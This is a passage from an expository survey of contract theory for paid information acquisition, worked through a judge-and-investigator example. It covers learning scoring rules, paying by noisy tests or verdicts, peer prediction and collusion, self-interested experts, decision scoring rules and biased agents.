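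Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a general procedure in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*. The agent has K methods, and each can produce up to C different observations. The principal doesn't know what each method costs or how informative it is. She uses proper scoring rules, so she can learn how informative a method is from the beliefs the agent reports. She learns the difference in cost between two methods by searching for payments at which the agent switches from one to the other.

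In each round, the principal picks the method that would be most profitable on an optimistic reading of what she has seen so far. If it earns less than she hoped, she still learns more about it. Her estimates may be slightly wrong, so she blends the payments she has calculated with a payment rule she knows will make the agent choose that method. She reduces the weight on the known rule as her estimates improve.

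Regret now means the total shortfall over T rounds compared with using the best scoring rule every time. Chen and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than

K² × C × T^(2/3)

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the payments and payoffs. The average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), and the principal needs a thousand times as many rounds to cut this bound to a tenth. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a question with many possible answers isn't harder for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

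The principal must start with one known payment rule for each method that makes the agent strictly prefer that method. Without these rules, if there are at least three methods and three possible beliefs, every procedure has cases in which regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never disappears. The payments that make the agent choose the best method may fall in such a narrow range that the principal never finds them. If each more expensive method adds less value per unit of extra cost than the one before, she can find a suitable rule for every method by using linear contracts, which pay the agent a share of her own payoff, and trying different shares.

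Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, ask how many rounds the principal needs to find a rule whose expected profit is within ε of the best. Chen and colleagues' procedure needs on the order of K⁶C³/ε³ rounds. Wang and colleagues reduce this to the order of MK/ε², where M is the number of beliefs the agent might end up with and is at most K × C. Halving the allowed error then takes four times as many rounds instead of eight. Their procedure needs fewer rounds when one method is clearly more profitable than the others. *Online Information Acquisition* (2023) extends this kind of learning to a principal who hires several unknown agents at once.

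Chen and colleagues assume that the principal can see which method the agent used, though not what it cost him, and so do Wang and colleagues. A court might be able to see the method if it required the technician to work in the court's own laboratory. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent considers only the current round. A technician who expected a hundred more cases might refuse to run the test at 0.70 so that the judge would think it cost more and pay him more in later cases.

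## What if the true state cannot be used in the contract?

In most of the contracts so far, the judge paid the investigator according to whether the defendant turned out to be guilty, but real judges seldom find out. Xia gives the example of a consultant who predicts a new product's long-term profits. The firm has to pay him years before anyone knows whether he was right.

If the payment can depend only on the report, no contract can make the investigator both learn the truth and report it. He must expect higher pay for a right report than for a wrong one, so his pay has to depend on something correlated with the truth. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" when the investigator is the principal's only source of information about the state.

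The prosecutor needs no such arrangement, because his payoff comes from the verdict itself and he can't lie in the persuasion model. He would run the same investigation even if nobody ever learned whether the defendant was guilty.

### Paying by a noisy test

In Xia's model, the principal can't contract on the state, but she can contract on the result of her own noisy experiment. The firm might use early sales figures, and the judge might use a follow-up test that comes too late for the verdict but in time to set the investigator's pay. In the model, the investigator is risk neutral, the judge can't fine him, and he can predict the test result only by learning about the defendant. Without this last assumption, he could study the laboratory instead of the case.

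Suppose the test is right 70 percent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the judge wants posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9. With the usual cost of 1.25(x − 0.3)², the investigator must still expect to be paid 1 more for a correct report than for a wrong one. If the judge pays him t when his report agrees with the test and nothing otherwise, he expects 0.7t for a correct report and 0.3t for a wrong one. The difference, 0.4t, must equal 1, so t is 2.5. His report agrees with the test 66 percent of the time, so he receives 1.65 on average. He would receive 0.90 on average if she could pay him according to the truth.

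| Accuracy of the test | Payment if report and test agree | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 2.50 | 1.65 |
| 60% | 5.00 | 2.90 |
| 51% | 50.00 | 25.40 |

With a noisier test, any given payment makes less difference between what the investigator can expect to earn for being right and for being wrong. She therefore has to pay more, and the investigator gets paid more often when wrong.

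The extra cost comes from the ban on fines. If she could fine him, she could choose payments with the same average in each state as the earlier break-even contract. With the 70 percent test, a report of guilt would pay 1.73 if the test result matched it and −2.03 if it didn't. A report of innocence would pay 0.48 if the result matched and −0.78 if it didn't. The average payment would still be 0.15, but the largest fine would more than double.

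### Which tests will do

With two states, any informative test lets the principal induce any learning the agent is capable of. With more states, different probability distributions over the states must produce different distributions of test results. If a table has a row for each state, showing how likely each result is in that state, Xia's condition is that no row is a linear combination of the others.

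A test can look reasonable and still fail. In one of Xia's examples, which we can read as a case with three suspects, the test points to A, B or C with these probabilities:

| | Points to A | Points to B | Points to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is guilty | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| B is guilty | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| C is guilty | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The test is most likely to name whoever is guilty. But B's row is the average of the other two, so each result has the same probability whether B did it or A and C are equally likely to have done it. For any report, an investigator who is sure B did it expects the same payment as one who has ruled B out but can't choose between A and C, so the judge can't reward an investigator for finding out which is true. A test that spreads its errors evenly over the wrong suspects always meets the condition.

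Xia shows that every contract that induces a given experiment has three parts. The first creates the gaps between reports that make the agent choose that experiment. The second is a bonus or fine that depends only on the test result. It doesn't affect what the agent learns, because he can't influence the test. The third is a set of side bets that are worth zero on average in every state. For example, if a test comes back blank for a fifth of defendants, guilty or not, the judge could attach to one report a bet that pays 4 on a blank and costs 1 otherwise. Nothing the investigator learns about the defendant changes the value of this bet. When the test meets the condition above, such bets disappear only if it has no more possible results than there are states, although Xia writes that they always disappear.

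### Choosing between two tests

Suppose the judge can choose between two follow-up tests, with probabilities taken from Xia's main example.

| | Balanced test: negative / positive | Sensitive test: negative / positive |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Guilty | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.8 |

From a prior of 0.3, the balanced test leads to a posterior of 0.155 or 0.50, and the sensitive test to 0.146 or 0.41. The sensitive test gives slightly stronger evidence of innocence but much weaker evidence of guilt, so neither test is more informative in Blackwell's sense. Yet motivating the investigator always costs less with the balanced test, whatever the judge wants him to learn and whatever his costs.

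With either test, she pays him only when his report and the test agree. Because the tests make mistakes, he can expect some pay for a wrong report, which she wants to keep low. The table shows his expected pay for a wrong report when she makes a right report worth 1 more than a wrong one, in expected pay, in one state and no more in the other.

| Gap of 1 in | Test | Wrong report, innocent defendant | Wrong report, guilty defendant |
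|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent cases | Balanced | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| Innocent cases | Sensitive | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Guilty cases | Balanced | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| Guilty cases | Sensitive | 0.833 | 0.333 |

The balanced test is cheaper in every comparison. Since these amounts are added together, it is also cheaper for any combination of gaps. For posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, which need a gap of 1 in both states, the judge pays 1.65 on average with the balanced test and 1.98 with the sensitive one.

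Xia traces the ranking to likelihood ratios. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Call the ratio ℓ₁ for a negative result and ℓ₂ for a positive one. With two states and two results, one test is always at least as cheap as another if and only if both of these differences are at least as large:

ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ and 1/ℓ₁ − 1/ℓ₂

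For the balanced test, both are 1.90. For the sensitive test, they are 1.20 and 1.88.

These differences measure how much incentive the judge gets for her money. When she rewards reports of guilt, each unit of pay the investigator expects for accusing an innocent person creates a gap of 1.90 between what the two reports can expect to pay in guilty cases with the balanced test, but only 1.20 with the sensitive one. Half of innocent defendants test positive on the sensitive test, so an investigator who accuses everyone is paid too often. The sensitive test's negative result is slightly stronger evidence, but this doesn't make up for the false positives, because the investigator responds only to the gap in pay.

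The ranking would be different for a worker whose effort makes success more likely. Because he can change the state, the level of pay in each state also motivates him. Xia notes that the right ranking for that problem, again with two states and two results, is Blackwell's, which ranks neither of these tests above the other.

Everyone can see the test result in Xia's model. If the judge alone saw it, she could save 2.5 by claiming that it contradicted the report. Whitmeyer and Zhang describe unfinished work by Kleiner and Whitmeyer on a principal who sees the true state but can't contract on it. Kleiner and Whitmeyer's solution relies on a mediator and on the principal having plenty of money. The agent occasionally learns almost everything, and the principal pays a penalty if this exposes a probable lie.

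### Paying by what the principal decides

A principal's decision is often public even when her evidence is private, so a contract can depend on the decision. Baseball scouts earn bonuses when a prospect they recommended makes the team, and recruiters often earn a share of the salary when a firm hires their candidate. Whitmeyer and Zhang point out that such contracts require the principal to have some information of her own. After a scout finds a prospect, the club evaluates the player at its training facility. The scout's contract can't refer to that private evaluation, but it can refer to whether the club signs the player, which partly reveals what the evaluation found.

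Suppose the judge privately sees the result of the balanced test before her verdict, and the payment depends only on the report and the verdict. If the investigator's posteriors are 0.1 and 0.9, the test never changes her mind, so she always follows his report. The payment then depends only on his report, and he has no reason to work. If her test were so accurate that she always followed it, she would have no reason to hire him. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that, with a two-result signal and no randomising, she must follow her own signal after one of his reports and ignore it after the other.

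Posteriors of 0.1 and 0.6 fit this pattern. After a report of innocence, she acquits whatever the test shows. After a report of guilt, she convicts if the test is positive and acquits if it is negative. The cheapest contract without fines pays 1.375 for a report of innocence, 3.125 for a report of guilt that leads to a conviction, and nothing for one that leads to an acquittal.

| Payment depends on the report and | Average payment |
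|---|---|
| The true state | 0.43 |
| The test result | 0.92 |
| The verdict | 1.50 |

The verdict is a worse guide than the test because the judge acquits after every report of innocence. If payment depends on the verdict, she can't withhold it when her test contradicts the report.

Fines would reduce the average payment to 0.125, but an investigator who could leave after learning would still keep 0.05 after his costs. The judge cannot remove this rent because she can choose only one number in the contract freely. If she could contract on the true state, she could choose one for each state and use them to remove the rent.

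Basing payment on the verdict can also distort the verdict. After a report of guilt, convicting costs the judge 3.125 more than acquitting, with or without fines. If her test is also positive, she thinks guilt is 78 percent likely. Convicting is then 56 percentage points more likely to be correct than acquitting, so she will convict only if a correct verdict is worth at least 5.6 to her. A judge who valued it at 4 would acquit a probably guilty defendant to avoid the fee. The investigator would foresee this and never report guilt.

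*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) models an agent whose noisy experiment determines whether a firm launches a product. Paying the agent a bonus for a launch has a further weakness, because it partly rewards the agent for the experiment's errors.

### Comparing several reports

A judge with no test of her own can check one investigator's report against another's. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) derives the cheapest such contract for a principal who hires experts with no stake in the decision. Each expert chooses an effort e between 0 and 0.5 and gets the right answer with probability 0.5 + e. Their errors are independent, and the principal can't fine them. The cheapest contract pays them only when all their reports agree.

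In one of Azrieli's examples, the two states are equally likely, effort costs 10e², and the principal wants two experts who are each right 75 percent of the time. She pays each of them 10 if they agree. They agree 62.5 percent of the time, so each receives 6.25 on average, compared with 3.75 if she could pay according to the truth. At our judge's prior of 0.3 for guilt, an expert could guess innocence without looking, so she has to pay more for agreement on guilt (11.61) than for agreement on innocence (9.82), and the average payment rises to 6.52.

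When an expert's report is checked against a colleague's, the principal must pay him more if the colleague is less accurate. In the example with equal priors, an expert who is right 75 percent of the time is paid 13.75 on average if his colleague is right 60 percent of the time, but only 4.38 if his colleague is right 90 percent of the time. The principal can therefore save money by asking the weaker expert to do more work. Raising his accuracy from 60 to 75 percent lowers the total bill for both experts from 15.95 to 12.50.

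Azrieli also finds that equal effort is often a poor choice, even when the experts are identical. Two experts who are right 7/8 and 5/8 of the time are more informative together than two who are each right 3/4 of the time. The second pair is still more informative than three experts who are each right 2/3 of the time.

Organisations already use this method. In 2013, a US National Science Foundation programme had grant applicants review one another's proposals, and adjusted the ranking of each applicant's proposal according to how well their reviews matched the group's. Clients on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk can give several workers the same task and pay only those whose answers match.

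The danger is collusion. If both experts agree to say "guilty" without investigating, each earns 10, compared with 5.63 after costs for honest work. No contract based only on their reports can rule out an equilibrium in which nobody works, because an expert whose colleagues' reports are unrelated to the truth gains nothing by learning it.

Azrieli shows how to make collusion less attractive in the two-expert example. The principal adds a third message, a "challenge". One expert earns slightly more than 10 for sending it if his colleague says "guilty", and the other earns slightly more than 10 for sending it if his colleague says "innocent". Whichever answer they agree on, one of them would rather challenge it. An honest expert can't predict his colleague's report well enough to profit from a challenge, if the principal also adds a small payment for ordinary reports, whether or not the two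 reports match. In the best remaining equilibrium without work, both experts guess at random and earn about 5 each, less than they would earn from honest work.

Computer scientists study similar schemes, called *peer prediction*. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) covers the case where each person judges many items. One approach pays people according to the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one set of reports reveals about the other. Two investigators who say "guilty" in every case then earn nothing, because their reports never vary. They could still collude by basing their reports on something irrelevant, such as the first letter of the defendant's surname. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) evaluates such schemes by the smallest budget that produces a given level of effort without fines.

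*Managing Information Production in Teams* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2024) studies a principal who faces a stream of related decisions and must divide the tasks among several agents. She learns about more things if the agents work on different tasks, but she can monitor them better if their tasks overlap, because they can check one another. When she doesn't randomise, her best design links the agents in a chain of peer monitoring.

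When there is only one agent and nothing to compare his report with, the principal can sometimes give him a stake. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) considers an owner who asks an expert to value an item such as an antique or a used car. The owner accepts some risk of having to sell the item to the expert for less than its value, which gives the expert a reason to find out the value and report it truthfully.

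### Paying for a result when the care behind it is hidden

A house buyer may not discover a leaking roof for years, but she can see the results of an inspector's tests. *Delegated information acquisition with moral hazard* (Chade and Kovrijnykh, 2016) studies an agent whose results are public but whose effort is hidden. The buyer sees only "good" or "bad", and a careless inspection can produce either. In Yoder's model, the principal could also tell how strong the evidence was, because she could verify the posterior.

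If pay cannot depend on the true state, the judge can motivate the technician only if care changes how often each test result occurs. Suppose the test is right with probability 0.5 + e, where e is the technician's level of care and costs the technician 10e². If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a careless test (e = 0) comes back positive 50 percent of the time. A test that is right 75 percent of the time comes back positive only 40 percent of the time, because most defendants are innocent. Negative results are therefore more likely when the technician takes care, so the judge should pay for those.

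| Prior probability of guilt | Result she pays for | Payment for that result | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Negative | 12.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.40 | Negative | 25.00 | 13.75 |
| 0.45 | Negative | 50.00 | 26.25 |
| 0.50 | No payment works | – | – |
| 0.60 | Positive | 25.00 | 13.75 |

At a prior of 0.5, half the results are positive however careful the technician is, so the results contain no evidence of his effort. Close to 0.5, motivating him costs more than the information is worth. But the judge is also least sure of the right verdict there and would value information most. If she could compare reports from two technicians, she would have to pay them only 6.25 each.

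The threshold isn't always 0.5. If care helps only to detect faults in bad houses, it always makes bad results more common, so the buyer should reward bad news whatever the prior. Chade and Kovrijnykh contrast this with ordinary production, where a principal wouldn't pay for effort that made failure more likely. A buyer who keeps looking at other houses should delay the payment until she buys one, but promise the inspector more after each bad report. All this requires results that the inspector can't fake, since he could otherwise invent faults to be paid more.

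A principal who wants to persuade someone else faces a related problem if she has to delegate the investigation. In *Information Design with Agency*, the agent can secretly replace the procedure she designed with a default one, and she can pay him only according to the resulting message. The messages that would best persuade her audience may reveal little about which procedure he used, so she may have to accept less persuasive evidence to pay him less.

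## What if the paid agent also cares about the decision, or comes to care?

Many experts are paid for their information and also care about the decision, unlike the prosecutor, who isn't paid for his evidence, and the investigator, who works only for pay. For example, a manager who forecasts demand for a new product may want the company to develop it in his own division. Other experts start out indifferent to the decision but come to care because of the payment terms in their contract.

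### Cancelling an interest

Suppose the judge can hire only the prosecutor. A conviction is still worth 1 to him, but he now reports in private and can lie. If the judge pays him 1 for each acquittal, he gets 1 whatever the verdict, so he no longer has a stake in it. He also has no reason to investigate, so on top of that payment she has to add the kind of contract she would offer an investigator.

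Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proves that every payment rule that makes such an expert honest has this form. For a report r in state ω, the principal pays

S(r, ω) − b(d(r), ω)

where S is a proper scoring rule, d(r) is the decision she takes after the report, and b is what that decision is worth to the expert. The expert receives b from the decision itself, so his total payoff is S, and he reports honestly. Boutilier's example is a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall that belongs to the forecaster's relative. The mayor should deduct whatever the forecaster gains from a booking.

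The judge wants posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9. If the investigator has no stake and the usual cost of 1.25(x − 0.3)², the cheapest contract without fines pays 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. The cheapest contract changes if the investigator is a prosecutor with an interest in the decision.

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator reports guilt | 1 | 0 |
| Investigator reports innocence | 0 | 1 |
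| Prosecutor reports guilt | 0 | 0 |
| Prosecutor reports innocence | 0 | 2 |

The prosecutor needs no payment for correctly reporting guilt, because he already benefits from the conviction. But he needs a payment of 2 for clearing an innocent defendant, half of it to make up for the lost conviction. The judge pays him 1.35 on average, compared with 0.90 for the investigator.

If the judge can impose fines, the prosecutor is cheaper to hire than the investigator. The judge can take the investigator's break-even contract and deduct 1 from both payments for a report of guilt. The investigation costs the prosecutor 0.15, but it leads to a conviction a quarter of the time, and that chance is worth 0.25 to him. If the judge would acquit without his evidence, he is therefore willing to pay the judge 0.10 on average for the job. Whitmeyer and Zhang remark that a known interest acts like a change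 in the cost of learning, and here the change is from a cost of 0.15 to a gain of 0.10.

The price also depends on what the expert thinks will happen if he stays silent. If the prior were 0.6, the judge would convict by default, and the prosecutor would refuse any contract that left him with less than 1. Boutilier considers a principal who wants the expert to take part no matter what decision he expects her to make without him. The cheapest rule that guarantees this pays the expert the difference between what his favourite decision is worth to him and what her actual decision is worth to him. For the prosecutor, that is the bonus of 1 for each acquittal. Boutilier therefore advises principals to choose experts whose interests are close to their own, or whose stake is small compared with what the decision is worth to the principal.

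Prediction markets also become more expensive when forecasters care about the decision. A forecaster earns money there only by improving on the previous forecast, so one who likes the decision that forecast will lead to may prefer to stay out, even if he knows the forecast is wrong. The principal may have to subsidise the market to get him to take part.

### When the judge misjudges the interest

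Suppose the judge offsets a conviction value of 1, but a conviction is actually worth 1.2 to the prosecutor, so he keeps a stake of 0.2. If he already has a belief and only has to report it, he will report guilt whenever his belief is 0.4 or higher, although the judge would want to convict only from 0.5. He therefore lies only when his belief is between 0.4 and 0.5, where convicting lowers her expected payoff by at most 0.2.

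Boutilier derives general limits of this kind. If the principal knows each of the expert's benefits to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if she estimates every benefit at the same point in its range, such as the midpoint. The more sharply the scoring rule curves, the less he distorts his report. She needs sharp curvature only near the beliefs at which her decision changes, especially where choosing the wrong action would do her the most harm.

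She could also keep her threshold secret, which makes lying less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Or she could randomise, so that the chance of a conviction rises smoothly with the reported belief instead of jumping at 0.5. This can restore honesty if the rule is sharply curved, but she will sometimes choose the verdict she thinks is wrong.

Boutilier's expert already has his information. If the prosecutor still has to investigate, the mistake changes what he learns.

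| Prosecutor's remaining stake in a conviction | Posteriors | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 and 1 | 82.5% |
| 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.8 | 92.5% |

The prior favours acquittal, so an agent with no stake in the verdict is tempted to save effort by reporting innocence. A slight wish to convict makes him look harder. Leaving him a little of his interest in conviction therefore improves the verdicts, while offsetting too much of it makes them worse.

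### Interests that the contract creates

If a contract pays an otherwise indifferent investigator b for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal, he has the same payoff as a prosecutor who values a conviction at b. With κ = 1.25 and b of at least 0.3125, he runs the prosecutor's favourite investigation, with posteriors of 0 and 0.5, if he has to disclose the result. If he can lie, he just reports guilt.

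Paying for how well the decision turned out may be less safe than it seems, because the principal often sees only the result of the action she took. Suppose a court must send an offender to one of two rehabilitation programmes. An expert believes that programme A has a 60 percent chance of success and programme B a 10 percent chance. The court asks for both probabilities, picks the programme with the higher one, and pays the expert 1 minus the squared error of his forecast for that programme.

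If he is honest, the court picks A and he expects to earn 0.76. But B will almost certainly fail, so its result is easier to predict, and an honest forecast for B would earn him 0.91. He therefore says that A has a 5 percent chance of success. The court picks B, and nobody finds out that he lied about A. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces the failure to the report determining which outcome the principal observes.

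Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a principal who always takes the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that they proved no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert the right incentives in this case. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so the expert earns as much from a programme that is sure to fail as from one that is sure to succeed.

One solution is to give every action some chance of being chosen. Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out which scoring rules are proper for such randomised decisions. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, studied markets in which several experts inform the decision. In the formula given in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), the principal divides an ordinary proper score for the chosen action by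 the probability with which she chose it.

Suppose the court picks the better-looking programme 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. An honest expert then expects

0.95 × (0.76 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.91 / 0.05) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing which programme the court favours, and he does best to forecast both honestly. But the court has to send one offender in 20 to a programme it believes is useless, and it may then owe him as much as 20. Cutting that chance to 1 percent leads to fewer bad choices but raises the largest payment to 100.

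### Selling shares in the decision

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principal always follows the expert's recommendation and never randomises. They ask which payments make him recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. They find that she can give him a strict incentive to be honest about only one feature of the result, her expected payoff from the recommended action. If she also rewarded him for accurately forecasting the variance or the probability of a particular outcome, he would start to favour actions whose results are easy to predict.

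Every rule that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays him a fixed amount per unit of the principal's payoff. Suppose the court values a success at 1 and sells shares at a rising price, so that an expert who buys q shares pays q²/2 in total. He keeps buying until the next share costs as much as he expects it to pay. If he recommends A, he buys 0.6 of a share and expects a profit of 0.18. If he recommends B, he buys 0.1 of a share and expects a profit of 0.005. He therefore recommends A, and the court can infer from his purchase that he gives it a 60 percent chance of success.

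The price schedule must not depend on which action he recommends. Otherwise he might recommend an action because its shares were cheap. With several experts, the principal also must not let anyone bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure will try to cause it. But she can safely reward an expert for predicting evidence that she will see before she acts, since his recommendation can't affect it.

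*Joint Scoring Rules* instead uses at least two experts. The principal scores them against each other, so that one expert's gain is another's loss, and takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any expert. An expert then gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable action, because a rival with the same knowledge can predict it just as well. She can therefore always take the best action without randomising.

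The judge and Boutilier's mayor avoid this whole problem, because they can check the report against the truth whatever they decide.

### When the agent also makes the decision

If the agent both investigates and decides, the usual advice is to give him a share of what the decision earns. Clark and Reggiani show how to adjust that share when payments can't be negative or exceed the principal's payoff. They also assume that the agent has a limited capacity for learning. Every efficient contract then pays, for decision d in state θ,

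αy(d, θ) − β(θ) − γ(d, θ)

Here y is the principal's payoff, α is the agent's share, β is a deduction that depends only on the state, and γ is a distortion that changes what the agent learns.

In their example, an investor's financial adviser chooses between a risky and a safe asset. The risky asset's price falls with probability 2/3. The table adds the adviser's earnings from a half share, before and after the state deduction.

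| | Price falls | Price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's payoff, risky asset | 0 | 10 |
| Investor's payoff, safe asset | 5 | 5 |
| Half share, risky asset | 0 | 5 |
| Half share, safe asset | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After deduction, risky asset | 0 | 2.5 |
| After deduction, safe asset | 2.5 | 0 |

Even the worse asset earns the investor 5 when the price rises, so she can deduct half of that from the adviser's pay in that state. He still gains 2.5 by choosing correctly, but she no longer pays him for the price rise itself. Buying the safe asset without research would earn him 1.67 on average instead of 2.50.

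The capacity limit determines how large the share should be. Once the adviser is learning as much as he can, a larger share costs the investor more without getting her any more information. Advisers who can learn more therefore receive larger shares.

The state deduction saves money without affecting the research. The distortion saves more money but makes the research worse, so the principal uses it only after the other two adjustments have reached their limits. The distortion can be large, as in the judge's contract without fines. When a correct verdict was worth 4 to her, a full share would have paid the investigator 4 for each one, but her best contract paid 0.83 for clearing an innocent defendant and 1.21 for accusing a guilty one.

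The principal can't discourage a mistake by cutting a payment that is already zero. She has to change other payments, and which ones work best depends on how learning about one state affects the cost of learning about another. Clark and Reggiani prove that the distortion reduces to a fixed charge or bonus for each decision if and only if the agent's cost of learning is the entropy cost. The charge applies to decisions that often leave the agent with nothing.

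When the contract can't refer to the state directly, the decision may determine how much anyone learns about the state. Clark and Reggiani cite work by Zermeño in which the principal therefore distorts the decision, so that the agent more often takes an action that reveals the state, even if another action looks better at the time.

### Persuading through a hired agent

The prosecutor may have to hire someone else to investigate. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues study this problem. A principal hires an intermediary, who secretly chooses an experiment, and a receiver sees the result and acts. The principal can base the payment only on the receiver's action. Their examples of intermediaries include credit rating agencies, consultants, and AI auditors who decide how extensively to test a system before certifying it.

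If the prosecutor hires the investigator with no stake, paying according to the verdict works well. He can pay 0.20 after a conviction and charge 0.1125 after an acquittal. The difference of 0.3125 is just enough to get the investigation he wants, with a conviction rate of 60 percent. The average payment is 0.075, which exactly covers the cost of learning. If he can't charge the investigator, he does best to pay about 0.27 for each conviction and accept a conviction rate of 57 percent, which lowers his payoff from 0.525 to about 0.416.

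Suppose a court service hires the same investigator because it wants correct verdicts. It would like posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, but no payment based on the verdict can produce them. The judge convicts at 0.5, so reaching a posterior of 0.9 takes the investigator more work than reaching 0.5 and earns him no more. He will never go past 0.5, however large the bonus. The court service can therefore buy only evidence that leaves the accuracy of the verdicts unchanged. Whitmeyer and Zhang's principal could get almost any experiment because her payments varied with the true state as well as the report.

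An agent who cares about accuracy already has some incentive to investigate, and the court service can add to it. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 0.5 to the investigator. On a flat fee he learns nothing, because halving the stake has the same effect as doubling the cost of investigating. If the court service adds a bonus of 0.1 for each conviction, he investigates until his posterior probability of guilt is 0.2 or 0.6, and 75 percent of verdicts are correct instead of 70. No other bonus makes the verdicts more accurate than this, because he finds evidence of guilt less often with a smaller bonus and settles for weaker evidence with a larger one. Once the bonus reaches 0.2, he settles for a posterior of 0.5, which doesn't improve the verdicts.

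When the principal can charge the intermediary, Youmbi Fotso and colleagues find that the cheapest way to get any feasible experiment costs her

outside option − the intermediary's own benefit from the experiment + the cost of learning

She therefore chooses the feasible experiment that maximises the sum of both parties' benefits minus the cost of learning. For example, if the court service hires the prosecutor, it could charge him a flat 0.525 and let him investigate as he likes. He would get convictions 60 percent of the time and break even after the charge and his costs. Verdicts would be no more accurate than with no evidence, but the court service's payoff would be 0.70 + 0.525 = 1.225, compared with 0.75 if it could hire the investigator at the first-best cost. This arrangement is best for the court service because its payoff counts a unit of money the same as a correct verdict.

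### An agent who can fall back on his usual method

The agent in *Information Design with Agency* has fewer ways to cheat. He can either follow the principal's procedure or secretly use his default one, which saves him a cost of c. Both procedures have the same set of possible messages. For example, a consultant must recommend either building or not building, whichever procedure he uses. The principal pays the agent according to the message and can't fine him.

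The cheapest contract pays for a single message. If that message has probability p under the new procedure and φ under the default, the payment must be c/(p − φ), so that switching to the new procedure raises the agent's expected pay by c. The principal therefore wants a message that is much more common under the new procedure than under the default.

*Information Design with Agency* illustrates this with a municipality that wants the transport ministry to build a new line. The ministry builds only if the line is at least 50 percent likely to be worthwhile. Suppose the prior probability that it is worthwhile is 0.2, and the municipality gains 0.7 from a worthwhile line and 0.3 from a useless one. The consultant's default study recommends building half the time, which is too weak to persuade the ministry. A new study costs him 0.03. The municipality pays him only when he recommends not building.

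| Study recommends building | Ministry's posterior if it does | Payment for "do not build" | Average payment | Municipality's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 28% of the time | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 20% of the time | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The first row is the study the municipality would choose if it could run the study itself. It recommends against building 60 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the default rate of 50 percent, so nearly all the gain goes to the consultant. The second study is less persuasive but costs much less, and it is the municipality's best choice. The municipality's difficulty in controlling its consultant also benefits the ministry, which gets better evidence and now strictly prefers to build when the study recommends it, instead of being indifferent.

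This effect depends on the ban on fines. If the municipality could fine the consultant, it could pay just c on average to get any study whose message frequencies differed from the default's.

### Would a principal choose a biased agent?

The prosecutor with a leftover stake of 0.2 produced more accurate verdicts than an agent with no stake. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, find a similar benefit when the principal can't pay the agent at all. Their agent wants the right decision as much as the principal does, but only he has to put in the effort to learn. She can choose among agents with different priors, which she knows from their reputations.

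If the agent can only learn the whole truth or nothing, the judge should hire the agent who is least sure whether the defendant is guilty. An agent who thinks guilt is 30 percent likely will pay up to 0.3 to learn the truth, and one who thinks it is 50 percent likely will pay up to 0.5. When the agent can choose any experiment, his prior also affects what he looks for. The table shows what different agents would do for our judge under the entropy cost with κ = 1.

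| Agent's prior for guilt | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants acquitted | Correct verdicts at the judge's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16% | 97% | 73% |
| 0.40 | 51% | 88% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.60 | 87% | 52% | 62% |

An agent who shares the judge's prior is so confident of innocence that he barely investigates. The agent at 0.50 learns more but convicts too many innocent people, and the one at 0.60 does worse than the 70 percent she would get by acquitting everyone. For a judge whose prior is p, the best agent has a prior of

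√p / (√p + √(1 − p))

which is about 0.40 when p is 0.3. He leans the same way as she does but is less sure. The formula doesn't contain κ, so she would choose the same agent however hard the learning was.

A biased preference can have the same effect as a different prior. An agent who shares the judge's prior but gains an extra 0.19 from each conviction would make the same choices as the agent whose prior is 0.40. Ilinov and colleagues prove that the two kinds of bias are interchangeable in their model, and that paying the agent for particular actions can't do better. In this example, if the judge paid the 0.19 herself, she would spend 0.046 on average to improve her payoff from the verdicts by only 0.036, while an agent who already had the bias would give her the same improvement without the payment.

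They also find that, in the two-state case, a principal whose agent has the best bias gains nothing by adding a bonus for correct decisions. She also gains nothing by restricting the actions of an agent who shares her prior. In other models she does gain from such restrictions, because banning a safe option forces the agent to find out which risky option is best.

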